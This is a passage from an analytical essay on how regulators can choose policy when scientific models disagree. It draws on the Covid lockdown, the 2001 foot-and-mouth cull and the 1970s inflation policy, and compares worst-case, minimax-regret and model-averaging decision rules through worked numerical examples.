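Heneghan and Jefferson go further, arguing that the model's assumptions are untestable and that the effect of the legal lockdown is hard to isolate because many people had already cut their travel and social contact before 23 March (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Both criticisms are fair. But their claim that the modelling never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal is wrong, since Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine*.

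The timing of the peak also raises doubt about whether compulsion made the difference. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April 2020, whereas a graph shown to Johnson on 24 March put the peak around 15 to 20 April. People who died of Covid-19 typically did so about three weeks after infection, so infections may have stopped growing at about the time the lockdown began, or slightly before. That would strengthen the case for early voluntary measures.

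The direction of the estimate seems much more reliable than its size. Fewer infections at the start of restrictions means fewer deaths in that wave under almost any model of a growing epidemic, but not necessarily fewer deaths overall. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner, and according to the BBC, Hallett does not suggest that the total British toll of 227,000 would have been lower.

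### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

Ministers moved much faster against foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. Vets confirmed the first case of the British epidemic on 20 February 2001, and by mid-March the disease was spreading faster than officials could slaughter infected herds. Several teams of modellers, using different equations, forecast that the existing measures would not contain it, but that faster slaughter, extended to neighbouring farms, would bring it under control. In late March the government set a target of killing susceptible animals on infected farms within 24 hours and on adjoining farms within 48.

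The last case came at the end of September. By then the epidemic had cost the country about £8 billion and more than six million animals were dead, many of them healthy ones that farmers could no longer feed or move because of the restrictions.

In *Use and Abuse of Mathematical Models* (2006), the vets Paul Kitching, Michael Thrusfield and Nick Taylor argued that new cases had peaked before the cull of neighbouring farms could have had much effect, and that the models were unfit to guide such a policy. The teams had fitted their models to the same incomplete early records of which farm had infected which. The models also used distance between farms as the main guide to risk, so they could rate two farms on opposite banks of a river as dangerous to each other as two that shared a gate. The models' agreement was therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of teams.

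Later experiments challenged another assumption. Charleston and colleagues (2011), in *Relationship Between Clinical Signs and Transmission of an Infectious Disease*, housed healthy cattle with infected ones and found that infected animals began passing on the virus about half a day, on average, after they first showed signs of illness. If that holds on farms, prompt diagnosis reduces the need to kill neighbouring herds. The finding is less reassuring for sheep, because farmers can easily miss their symptoms.

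Modellers who advised the government have defended the 2001 cull as the reason the epidemic did not grow much larger, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Whether or not they are right, the cull is a poor example of acting despite disagreement between models, because the models agreed. Their agreement helped to justify an irreversible measure before anyone had properly examined what the models had in common.

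### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution predict that acting on unproven dangers will lead governments to regulate many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this prediction in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation.

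They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if regulators had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised, but no regulation followed | 11 |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 |
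| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false positive | 4 |

The four cases were the 1976 US swine flu vaccination, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the long US reluctance to approve irradiated food, and the extra maize planted in 1971 to offset losses from a crop disease that returned less severely than officials feared.

Swine flu was the most harmful of these cases. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The outbreak fitted several theories of the time, including one that major epidemics came every eleven years and another that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. President Ford's budget office asked whether scientists fully agreed with the proposal to vaccinate everyone. Ford then called a meeting of leading experts, who voted unanimously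 for the proposal.

That vote concealed some doubts. One member of the vaccine advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, of whom four developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the pandemic never came. Ford had obtained the agreement that a unanimity rule would require. Hansen and Tickner nonetheless doubt that his decision was clearly wrong on the evidence he had, because a returning virus could have killed millions. They conclude that officials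 should be open about disagreement instead of suggesting a consensus that does not exist.

The 88 cases are accusations, not a random sample of regulations, and 11 of them never led to any regulation, so four in 88 isn't the error rate of precautionary regulation. The result also depends on where the burden of proof lies, because the 32 cases left undecided by disputed evidence don't count as false positives. If all 32 turned out to involve regulation of something harmless, the total would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could check it.

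Some false alarms would never reach such a list. When a regulator bans a substance, companies lose much of their reason to study it, so evidence that it was harmless may never appear. Saccharin, one of the most thoroughly tested substances in the food supply, was an exception. The review is good evidence that critics have cited many bad examples, but weaker evidence for its broader conclusion that false positives are "few and far between".

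### What the cases cannot settle

The cases in which governments waited also have a selection problem. People write case studies of asbestos or leaded petrol because the early warnings proved right, and few historians look for warnings that proved wrong. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, only 5 of the 34 case studies in the two *Late lessons* volumes describe precautionary action. A reader could conclude that early warnings are nearly always correct, but a collection made up mostly of correct warnings cannot establish that.

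When precaution works, the harm it prevents does not happen, so researchers have to estimate it, which is easier for some hazards than others. Scientists can measure the chlorine that the 1987 ozone treaty kept out of the upper atmosphere, but for the British lockdown they have to model the epidemic that would have occurred without it. The evidence about the harm caused by waiting for models to agree therefore comes partly from models and shares their weaknesses.

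Disagreement is only one of many causes of delay. The European Environment Agency's list of common barriers to early action includes corporate opposition and political and financial short-termism, as well as scientists' high standards of proof. Producers of leaded petrol had a near-monopoly on research into its effects from the 1920s until the 1970s, so regulators had little independent evidence. The agency also notes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer, later and more widely spread. A minister weighing those costs might delay even if every model agreed. Uncertainty can also delay action when nobody requires models to agree. In one explanation of American inflation policy in the 1970s, a single model's forecast of disaster may have been enough to delay action.

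To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare governments that faced the same hazard with the same forecasts but required different amounts of agreement. The closest of these cases is the United Kingdom in the autumn of 2020. Hallett found that Scotland responded to outbreaks quickly with strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, while England and Wales acted later and had to impose broader measures. But there is no sign that the Scottish government required less agreement among its scientists than the others did.

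## Deciding by the worst case or by the largest regret

When the models disagree about every pair of options, a unanimity rule ranks none of them, and the regulator needs a second rule to choose. Two well-known rules work without probabilities for the models. The worst-case rule compares options by the largest loss that any plausible model forecasts for them. Minimax regret compares them by the most that each could fall short of the best option under the same model. In the example with three options and three models, the two rules select different measures, but neither selects doing nothing.

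### The worst-case rule

In the example, the largest losses are 200 for doing nothing (N), 100 for the moderate measure (M) and 60 for the strict measure (S). The regulator chooses the strict measure because its largest loss is the smallest of the three. Stewart's two-step procedure leads to the same choice.

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the rule, and the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it a foundation in the theory of choice in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). They described a person who has a set of probability distributions instead of one and values each option at its lowest expected utility across the set.

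Standard theory assumes independence, which means that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a certain outcome. Suppose one of two pests will attack a field, nobody knows which, and each of two sprays works against a different pest. A farmer may think the sprays equally good, yet prefer to treat half the field with each, because that saves half the crop for certain. Independence rules out this preference, but Gilboa and Schmeidler allow it and assume that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either.

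The rule ranks options by the highest average loss that any model forecasts for each, which is less cautious than ranking them by their worst possible outcomes. Model C's forecast of 200 for doing nothing, for example, is an average that could combine a large chance of no harm with a small chance of a loss far above 200. Adding ten near-copies of model B would change nothing unless one of them forecast a larger loss for some option than any existing model does.

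### From unanimous preferences to the worst case

Gilboa and colleagues (2010) use the worst-case rule to rank options when the models don't all agree on which is better, and they give the assumptions that lead to this rule. The final ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must not change abruptly when the proportions of a mixture change slightly.

Two further assumptions link this ranking to the unanimous preferences. Consistency requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. Default to certainty requires the person to choose an option with a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every distribution. Gilboa and colleagues proved that anyone who meets these conditions follows the worst-case rule and applies it to the same set of distributions that defines the unanimous preferences.

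The moderate measure, with losses of 20, 30 and 100, shows why. The regulator can compare it with an option that causes the same loss under every model. If that fixed loss is 101, the measure causes a smaller loss under all three models, so consistency requires the regulator to rank it at least as high. If the fixed loss is 99, the measure causes a larger loss under model C, so the regulator chooses the fixed loss. The same reasoning applies to every amount above or below 100, so the regulator must treat the moderate measure as equivalent to a certain loss of 100, its worst forecast. Likewise, doing nothing is equivalent to a certain loss of 200, and the strict measure to a certain loss of 60. Since the final ranking is transitive, the strict measure comes first.

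Defaulting to certainty can require the opposite of defaulting to the status quo. Suppose the regulator could buy up the hazardous product at a fixed loss of 70. Doing nothing is better under models A and B and much worse under model C. Under Bewley's inertia, the regulator does nothing, because the purchase is not better under every model. Under default to certainty, it makes the purchase, because doing nothing is not at least as good under every model. The forecasts for doing nothing run from 0 to 200, the widest range in the table, though it may feel safe because it is familiar. The two defaults coincide when the status quo is certain, as it roughly is for an investor who keeps cash but rarely is for a regulator facing a suspected hazard.

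None of the three original options has a fixed loss, so the assumption affects the choice between them only through comparisons with hypothetical options that do. A regulator who finds those comparisons artificial has less reason to accept the theorem's conclusion.

### The largest regret

The regret of an option under a model is its loss minus the loss of the best option under that model. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the decision maker chooses the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

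| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 30 | 140 | 140 |
| M: moderate measure | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| S: strict measure | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

The regulator takes the moderate measure instead of the strict one because the strict measure wastes 50 units if model A is right. This waste does not affect the choice under the worst-case rule because 50 is less than 60.

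The difference can be much larger. Suppose a cheap measure has losses of 0, 0 and 61 under three models, while an expensive one has a loss of 60 under each. The worst-case rule chooses the expensive measure, even though its loss is 60 units higher under two of the models and only one unit lower under the third. Minimax regret chooses the cheap measure, whose largest regret is 1.

In 2021 the economists Charles Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio proposed minimax regret as a way to choose climate policy under deep uncertainty about climate models. They added disagreement about the discount rate in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022). The discount rate determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 2 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts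 as about $14 today, and at 4 per cent as about $2. They used a range of rates to represent uncertainty about both facts and values, and their analysis pointed to a relatively low rate of 2 per cent.

The analyst can include discount rates by giving each combination of a climate model and a rate its own column in the table, then calculating regrets within each column. But a low rate gives more weight to damage in the distant future, so the columns with low rates may contain the largest regrets from doing too little. Someone who favours a high rate on moral grounds could object that the rule settles a dispute about values in favour of whichever rate produces the largest regrets.

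Another difficulty is that regret depends on the list of options. Suppose a court requires the regulator to take some measure, which removes doing nothing (N) from the list. The moderate measure (M) is then the best option under model A, with a loss of 20, so the largest regret of the strict measure (S) falls from 50 to 30. The largest regret of M is still 40. The regulator therefore switches from M to S, although no forecast has changed and it would not have chosen N anyway. This gives an official who prefers M a reason to keep N on the list.

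A defender of the regret rule can reply that the court's ruling changes what the regulator gives up. If model A is right, the strict measure loses 50 units more than doing nothing, but once doing nothing is illegal, it loses only 30 more than the best lawful option. This reply is reasonable if the option was really available, but not if someone added an impractical option to influence the result. The regulator can limit such manipulation by fixing the list of options before anyone calculates regrets and including only those it has the power and money to carry out. The worst-case rule avoids the problem because an option's score depends only on its own losses.

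### Weighing the worst against the best

A regulator may want to give the worst forecast a lot of weight without ignoring the best. One way is to put a weight a on an option's worst loss and 1 − a on its best, and choose the option with the lowest total. The three totals are:

N: 200a

M: 100a + 20(1 − a) = 20 + 80a

S: 60a + 50(1 − a) = 50 + 10a

Doing nothing has the lowest total if a is below 1/6, the moderate measure if a is between 1/6 and 3/7, and the strict measure if a is above 3/7. When a is 1, the rule is the same as the worst-case rule.

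In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2012) bases his α-precautionary principle on this rule, with α in place of a. He would ask officials to name the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and to say how optimistic or pessimistic to be in balancing them. He argues that politicians and the public can understand these questions, so the value judgements stay with the people who should make them instead of being hidden in technical analysis.

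Farber applies the principle to climate change. If the worst case is a loss of at least $1 trillion, the best case is no loss and α is 0.5, avoiding the risk is worth at least $500 billion. In a second, very optimistic calculation, α is only 0.01, the worst case is the collapse of the world economy, which he values at $1,000 trillion, and the best case is a gain of $1 trillion from warming. The expected cost of doing nothing is still about $9 trillion (0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1). The $1,000 trillion is an arithmetic slip, because the estimate he starts from, 10¹⁶ dollars, is $10,000 trillion. Using that figure would raise the answer to about $99 trillion and strengthen his case.

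The size of the worst case matters more here than the degree of pessimism. If the worst plausible loss were $50 trillion, the same α of 0.01 would make doing nothing look like a gain of about $0.5 trillion. Farber's catastrophic case relies on the economist Martin Weitzman's estimate of a 1 per cent chance of warming by 20 degrees, which Weitzman offered as a best guess.

Farber gives different advice on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, because its best case is so good. It might lead to new cancer treatments and cheap clean water, but some nanomaterials have damaged the lungs of mice. He would let research continue but restrict uses that might expose the public until more is known about the risks. He gives no figures for this case, so it is hard to tell how much of his advice comes from the principle and how much from common sense.

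Farber suggests that such rules can be understood as a wish to minimise regret, either at a disaster or at a missed benefit. But they resemble minimax regret only loosely. With a at 1/2, the weighted rule chooses the strict measure in the example, while minimax regret chooses the moderate one. The weighted rule also uses only the best and worst forecasts, so the moderate measure's score would stay the same if model B's forecast for it rose from 30 to 99.

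### When the remedy has the worst forecast

The worst-case rule selects the option with the smallest worst forecast loss, so it does not always favour precaution, despite its reputation. Suppose model A forecast losses of 250 from the moderate measure and 300 from the strict one because either would ruin a vital industry. The rule would then select doing nothing, whose worst forecast loss is only 200.

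Cogley and Sargent (2004) argue in *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* that fear of a disastrous remedy may help explain why American inflation stayed high for so long in the 1970s. They simulated a central bank that considers three models of how inflation and unemployment are related. In the Samuelson-Solow model, a country can permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the Solow-Tobin model, the reduction is only temporary. In the Lucas-Sargent model, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so a predictable policy of inflation does not lower it and the best inflation target is always zero.

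At the end of 1959, the simulated bank assigns a probability of 98 per cent to the Samuelson-Solow model and 1 per cent to each of the others. Every quarter it receives the actual figures for inflation and unemployment, re-estimates the models and revises their probabilities by Bayes's theorem. In the early 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, contradicting the Samuelson-Solow model. The probability of the Lucas-Sargent model reached about 50 per cent by 1973 and nearly 100 per cent by 1975. A bank that followed the most probable model would then have aimed for zero inflation.

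The simulated bank minimised its average loss across all three models, weighted by their probabilities. For most of the period before 1985, at least one of the two older models predicted that unemployment would grow without limit under zero inflation, making the loss under that model infinite. The average loss was then also infinite as long as the model had any positive probability, so the bank avoided zero inflation. From the end of 1975, it planned to reduce inflation only from 7.75 to 6.25 per cent over two years.

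This bank averaged across its models, and it behaved as if it followed the worst-case rule only because one forecast was so extreme. The probabilities it gave the models hardly affected its decisions. When Cogley and Sargent raised the starting probability of the Solow-Tobin model to as much as 60 per cent, the bank's policy in the 1970s was virtually the same. The bank could move towards low inflation only once the older models had stopped predicting disaster.

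The prediction of disaster depended heavily on a statistical choice. In the early 1970s, inflation and unemployment hardly moved together from quarter to quarter. An economist who used unemployment to explain inflation would conclude that unemployment had little effect, so only a long slump could bring inflation down. An economist who used inflation to explain unemployment would conclude that lower inflation would hardly raise unemployment. With the first approach, the two older models implied that reducing inflation by one percentage point for two years would lose between about a quarter and three-fifths of a year's national output. With the second, the implied loss was close to zero. A regulator would have learned more by examining that choice than by refining the models' probabilities.

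The simulation shows that caution could have delayed disinflation, but it is weaker evidence that caution did. The simulated bank's recommended inflation rate for the 1970s was often much higher and more erratic than the actual rate. The infinite losses are also artificial, since unemployment cannot exceed 100 per cent. With a finite limit, the models' probabilities would have mattered more. Cogley and Sargent see some truth in other explanations, such as the Federal Reserve's slowness to notice that productivity growth had fallen. But the fear of a costly disinflation was real, and in 1978 the economist Arthur Okun estimated that using a recession to lower inflation by one point would cost about $200 billion, roughly a tenth of national output.

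### Which worst cases are plausible

A single extreme forecast can determine the result, so the regulator's choice of which models to admit matters a great deal. If the regulator admitted any forecast that was merely possible, someone could always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution would cause, and the rule would give no useful advice.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the worst-case rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees. The other options must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and the threats must be realistic.

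In the example, the strict measure guarantees a loss of no more than 60. Choosing it is reasonable on Gardiner's conditions if model C is realistic, a loss of 100 would be intolerable, and the regulator cares little about wasting 50 units under model A. If people could tolerate a loss of 100, there would be no case for preferring the strict measure to the moderate one. The conditions make the rule much less extreme, but officials still have to decide which losses are intolerable.

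*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures our intuitions about the central cases. It proposes that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation together capture them better, and holds that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. This challenges Gardiner's idea of a single core principle, but a regulator could still use his conditions as a checklist for when to apply the worst-case rule.

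The regulator also needs a standard for which threats count as realistic. The philosopher Gregor Betz distinguishes between possibilities that scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know and possibilities that nobody has yet refuted. A regulator that considers only the first kind may overlook a danger because nobody has studied it, while one that considers both has to deal with many threats that further study would rule out. A sensible compromise might be to apply the same standard to forecasts of harm from the remedy and from the hazard, so that the regulator doesn't accept an untested forecast of economic ruin more readily than an untested forecast of ecological ruin.

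Norman, Read and colleagues (2015), in *Climate models and precautionary measures*, argue that people should cut carbon dioxide emissions even without any reliable climate models. They reason that there is only one planet and that large disturbances to complex systems can cause disproportionate and irreversible harm, so even a very improbable risk is unacceptable if it affects everyone. They put the burden of proof on those who deny the harm, once somebody has shown that the activity is large enough to cause it.

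The argument works best against the claim that poor models are a reason to worry less. It helps less in choosing between remedies, because a planetary-scale remedy, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, would also push a complex system into unfamiliar conditions. And without a forecast of some kind, nobody can say how fast emissions should fall.

Cogley and Sargent warn that a bank with too many exotic models might find no policy that avoids disaster under all of them. If probabilities are available, the regulator can use a method they mention, Occam's window, which drops any model whose probability falls below a threshold. By the late 1970s, the Samuelson-Solow model was very improbable and was the only one that still predicted disaster from zero inflation. Dropping it might have let the simulated bank act years earlier. The same threshold could also remove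 a correct warning of a rare catastrophe, so it should probably be lower for threats of irreversible harm.

### Less extreme forms of caution

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that their default to certainty is demanding, and that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option only by its worst expected result. They suggest that the final choice could use a smaller set of distributions than the unanimity test. In the example, the regulator might use all three models for the unanimity test but only A and B for the worst-case comparison. The largest losses would then be 60, 30 and 55, so the regulator would choose the moderate measure. It would need a good reason to leave out model C, since it would choose the strict measure if C were included.

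*Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio 2016) relaxes the assumption instead. In the 2010 theorem, if an uncertain option is not at least as good as some certain result under every model, the person must take the certain result. The weaker condition lets the person prefer the uncertain option, as long as there is some better certain result that they consider at least as good as every such option. The choice can still depend on every model in the set, but it no longer has to be based on the worst case alone.

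This allows a rule that gives each model a handicap, which the regulator subtracts from the model's forecast losses before finding the largest loss for each option. Suppose models A and B have no handicap and model C has one of 50 because its evidence is thinner. The largest adjusted losses are 150 for doing nothing, 50 for the moderate measure and 55 for the strict one, so the regulator chooses the moderate measure. Any handicap above 45 for model C would lead to the same choice. The rule is less extreme, but someone has to justify the handicap, which may be as hard as justifying a probability.

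People can also have reasons for caution when probabilities are precise. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which matters when probabilities are imprecise, from risk avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when probabilities are precise. It argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and that both can support giving bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. If that is right, a regulator could have grounds for caution even if the models agreed on every probability. But the regulator would then have to say how much extra weight a bad outcome deserves, which the strict worst-case rule does not require.

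### Changes of plan as information arrives

A regulator that follows the worst-case rule may choose one policy today, knowing that it will prefer another tomorrow whatever it learns in between. Bastianello and colleagues illustrate this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In their example, all the experts agree that sensitivity has a 1/3 chance of being low, but they know nothing about how the remaining 2/3 divides between medium and high.

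The government can choose policy F, which succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, or policy G, which succeeds if it is medium or high. In the worst case for F, high sensitivity is impossible and F has a 1/3 chance of success. G has a 2/3 chance however the probability is divided between medium and high sensitivity, so a government deciding by the worst case chooses G.

Next year scientists will find out whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies succeed. If it is not, F succeeds only if sensitivity is low, which now has a probability between 1/3 and 1, and G succeeds only if it is medium, which has a probability between 0 and 2/3. F's worst-case chance of success is therefore 1/3 and G's is 0, so the government switches to F. The government could have foreseen this switch, because F looks at least as good as G whichever result the scientists find.

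Bastianello and colleagues propose to prevent such reversals by adding imaginary experts, each of whom combines one real expert's opinion about what the scientists will find with another's opinion about what would follow from it. One such expert is sure that sensitivity is not high and that, in that case, it is low. This expert gives policy G no chance of success, while the worst chance for F is still 1/3. The government therefore chooses F from the start and has no reason to change.

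Adding imaginary experts to keep the government's decisions consistent over time can make it reject a policy that every real expert prefers. Suppose a third policy succeeds only if sensitivity is low. Every real expert gives it a 1/3 chance of success and gives G a 2/3 chance, so they all prefer G. Once the imaginary experts are included, the lowest chance is 1/9 for the third policy and 0 for G, so the worst-case rule chooses the third policy.

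Other economists think the demand for consistency is too strong. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom Bastianello and colleagues quote, find it compelling only for comparisons that missing probabilities do not affect. A government that shares this view can accept some changes of plan, but each one may be expensive if it has already built something. It could instead commit to policy G at the outset and keep the 2/3 chance of success on which all the experts agree. It would then have to stick to G even after learning that sensitivity is not high, when G might have no chance of success.

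## Weighting the models and scaling confidence to the stakes

Once a regulator accepts a model as plausible, the strength of the evidence for it has no effect on the choice under the worst-case rule or minimax regret. A regulator who thinks model C is possible but unlikely may not want its forecasts to determine the choice. Under model averaging, the regulator weights each model by how probable it is and chooses the option with the lowest average loss. This ranks every pair of options, even when the models disagree about which is better.

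In the example with three options and three models, equal weights give average losses of 86.7 for doing nothing (N), 50 for the moderate measure (M) and 55 for the strict measure (S). The regulator takes the moderate measure because its average loss is the lowest.

### Where the weights come from

Bayesian model averaging starts with prior weights, which reflect what the regulator believes before seeing the data. The regulator then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1 again:

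new weight of m = w_m × P(data under m) / (sum of w_k × P(data under k) over all models k)

Suppose the weights start equal and several years pass with little illness. The probability of such a record is 0.32 under model A, 0.06 under model B and 0.02 under model C. The new weights are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the average losses are 19 for N, 25.5 for M and 51.25 for S. The regulator now does nothing because that option has the lowest average loss.

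Model C still contributes to the average loss in proportion to the size of its forecasts. Its weight is only 5 per cent, but its forecast loss of 200 from doing nothing accounts for 10 of the 19 units of average loss for that option. If that forecast were above 330, the regulator would take the moderate measure.

Updating works well when the data test the points on which the models disagree. *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2017) gives the example of the website FiveThirtyEight, which weighted election polls by past performance and produced a combined forecast more accurate than any single poll. Elections happen often enough for analysts to learn which pollsters to trust.

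A new hazard may offer no such test. If all three models forecast little illness at today's exposure and differ only about exposures higher than anyone has recorded, they assign the same probability to the recorded data, and their weights stay the same however many years of data the regulator collects. A model could also gain weight by describing low exposures accurately, even if it omits the mechanism that would cause illness at high ones.

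Heal and Millner think the economic models used in climate policy have this problem. Each contains a damage function, which translates warming into lost economic output. The world has warmed only a little since the industrial revolution, so historical data provide little evidence about which damage function is right. Some modellers also enter the future path of world output by hand, so their models produce no growth forecast to test. Even a model that reproduced the last century's growth could be wrong about the next, because economists' theories of growth have a mixed record of prediction.

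### Penalising spread between the models

The moderate measure's average loss of 50 comes from forecasts of 20, 30 and 100. Under model averaging, it is as good as an option with a loss of 50 under every model. A cautious regulator might prefer the second option because its loss does not depend on which model is right.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, provide a way to express this preference while keeping the weights. Let w_m be the weight of model m and E_m(f) the expected utility of option f under it. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest value of

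V(f) = sum of w_m × φ(E_m(f)) over all models m,

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary model averaging. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, a bad forecast lowers the total by more than an equally good one raises it. The decision-maker then dislikes spread between the models.

When outcomes are measured as losses instead of utilities, squaring them has the same effect. The table shows each option's average loss and, to keep both figures on the same scale, the square root of its average squared loss.

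| Weights on A, B and C | Score | N | M | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Average loss | 86.7 | 50 | 55 | M |
| Equal | Root of average squared loss | 120.6 | 61.4 | 55.2 | S |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | Average loss | 19 | 25.5 | 51.25 | N |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | Root of average squared loss | 50.4 | 30.9 | 51.3 | M |

With equal weights, squaring moves the choice from the moderate measure to the strict one. The regulator accepts an average loss 5 units higher in return for a range of 50 to 60 instead of 20 to 100. With most of the weight on model A, squaring moves the choice from doing nothing to the moderate measure.

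Heal and Millner show that a decision-maker of this kind adjusts a policy as if the models with the worst forecasts had more weight. In the example, a regulator who gives the three models equal weights and squares the losses would judge a small change to the moderate measure as if the weights were about 13, 20 and 67 per cent, in proportion to the models' forecasts of 20, 30 and 100. The more sharply φ bends, the more weight shifts to the worst forecast. Klibanoff and colleagues note that the worst-case rule is the limit in which aversion to spread is infinite.

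This approach has the advantage of separating beliefs from caution. Two regulators who give the models equal weights might choose differently because one averages losses and the other averages their squares. They agree about the science and differ only in how much they dislike uncertainty about the models. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that under the worst-case rule, if one regulator uses a larger set of models than another, an observer can't tell whether that regulator is less certain or more cautious. The economist Larry Epstein later challenged the smooth model with thought experiments, but *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that they do not undermine this separation.

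Some decision theorists think it is irrational to dislike this kind of uncertainty. In an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn, although they have no reason to think red less likely in the second. Howard Raiffa replied that they could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, which would give them a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contained.

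Heal and Millner agree that this argument is strong for urns, but they say it depends on the symmetry between red and black. The regulator's options lack this symmetry. If the regulator tossed a coin between doing nothing and the strict measure, its expected loss would be 25 under model A, 57.5 under model B and 130 under model C, so the loss would still depend heavily on which model is right.

### Objections to weights

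Both kinds of averaging need weights, and different experts can defend very different ones. In *Model Uncertainty and Policy Choice*, the philosopher Isaac (2013) imagines two models of how cane toads, an invasive species, will spread across Australia. A statistician's model extrapolates from the toads' past movements and can reproduce their current distribution from their starting point in 1935. A biologist's model uses facts about the toads, such as how far they leap. It can't reproduce their past spread, but it represents the presumed mechanism. A government deciding how much to spend on culling toads this year has no agreed way to weigh the first model's fit with the past against the second's representation of the mechanism.

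With enough informative data, people who start with different weights will come to agree, as Isaac notes. But if the data do not distinguish between the models, the final decision may depend entirely on the weights the regulator started with.

Duplicated models can also distort the decision. Suppose a second research group publishes a near-copy of model C and the regulator gives all four models equal weight. The average loss rises to 62.5 for the moderate measure and 56.25 for the strict one, so the regulator switches to the strict measure although it has learned almost nothing. Seven versions of model A alongside one each of B and C would make doing nothing the best option. Splitting a single weight among near-copies would solve the problem in these cases. In practice, models overlap in less obvious ways, and the effective number of models is hard to estimate. Heal and Millner cite twenty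 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity and warn against simply combining them, because climate models share data, physical principles and equations.

The weights also add up to 1 over the models on the list, so they leave no weight for a model that nobody has built. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to allow for such omissions in its 2013 report by taking ranges that contained the middle 90 per cent of the models' results and calling them only "likely", meaning a probability above 66 per cent. But this doesn't help a regulator calculate an average. A regulator could reserve 10 per cent for an unknown model D, but would still need D's forecast for each option.

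Isaac replies to such objections that people choosing a policy can't avoid treating some outcomes as more likely than others, and that "if the modelers don't do it, then the politicians will". He would rather have the weights stated openly so that critics can dispute them. If two officials disagree about a ban, explicit numbers help to show whether they disagree about the probability of harm, how bad it would be, or how much risk to accept.

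The example gives this reply some support. Doing nothing has the lowest average loss only if model A has a weight of at least 60 per cent, so an official who does nothing because the models are too uncertain to weigh makes the same choice as someone fairly confident in the most reassuring model. The official may not hold that belief, though, and people can also choose by a rule that uses no weights, such as minimax regret. Isaac's argument is a good reason to ask which weights would justify a choice, but it doesn't show that any particular weights are right.

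### Higher stakes, more confidence

A single set of weights also leaves out how confident the regulator is in them. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a governor who has to decide whether to allow a factory near some maize fields. Experts disagree somewhat about how likely the factory's fumes are to reach the crops, but the governor settles on a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone then proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen will reach the fields is the same, but the possible benefits and damage are both a thousand times larger, and the governor is no longer willing to rely on the estimate.

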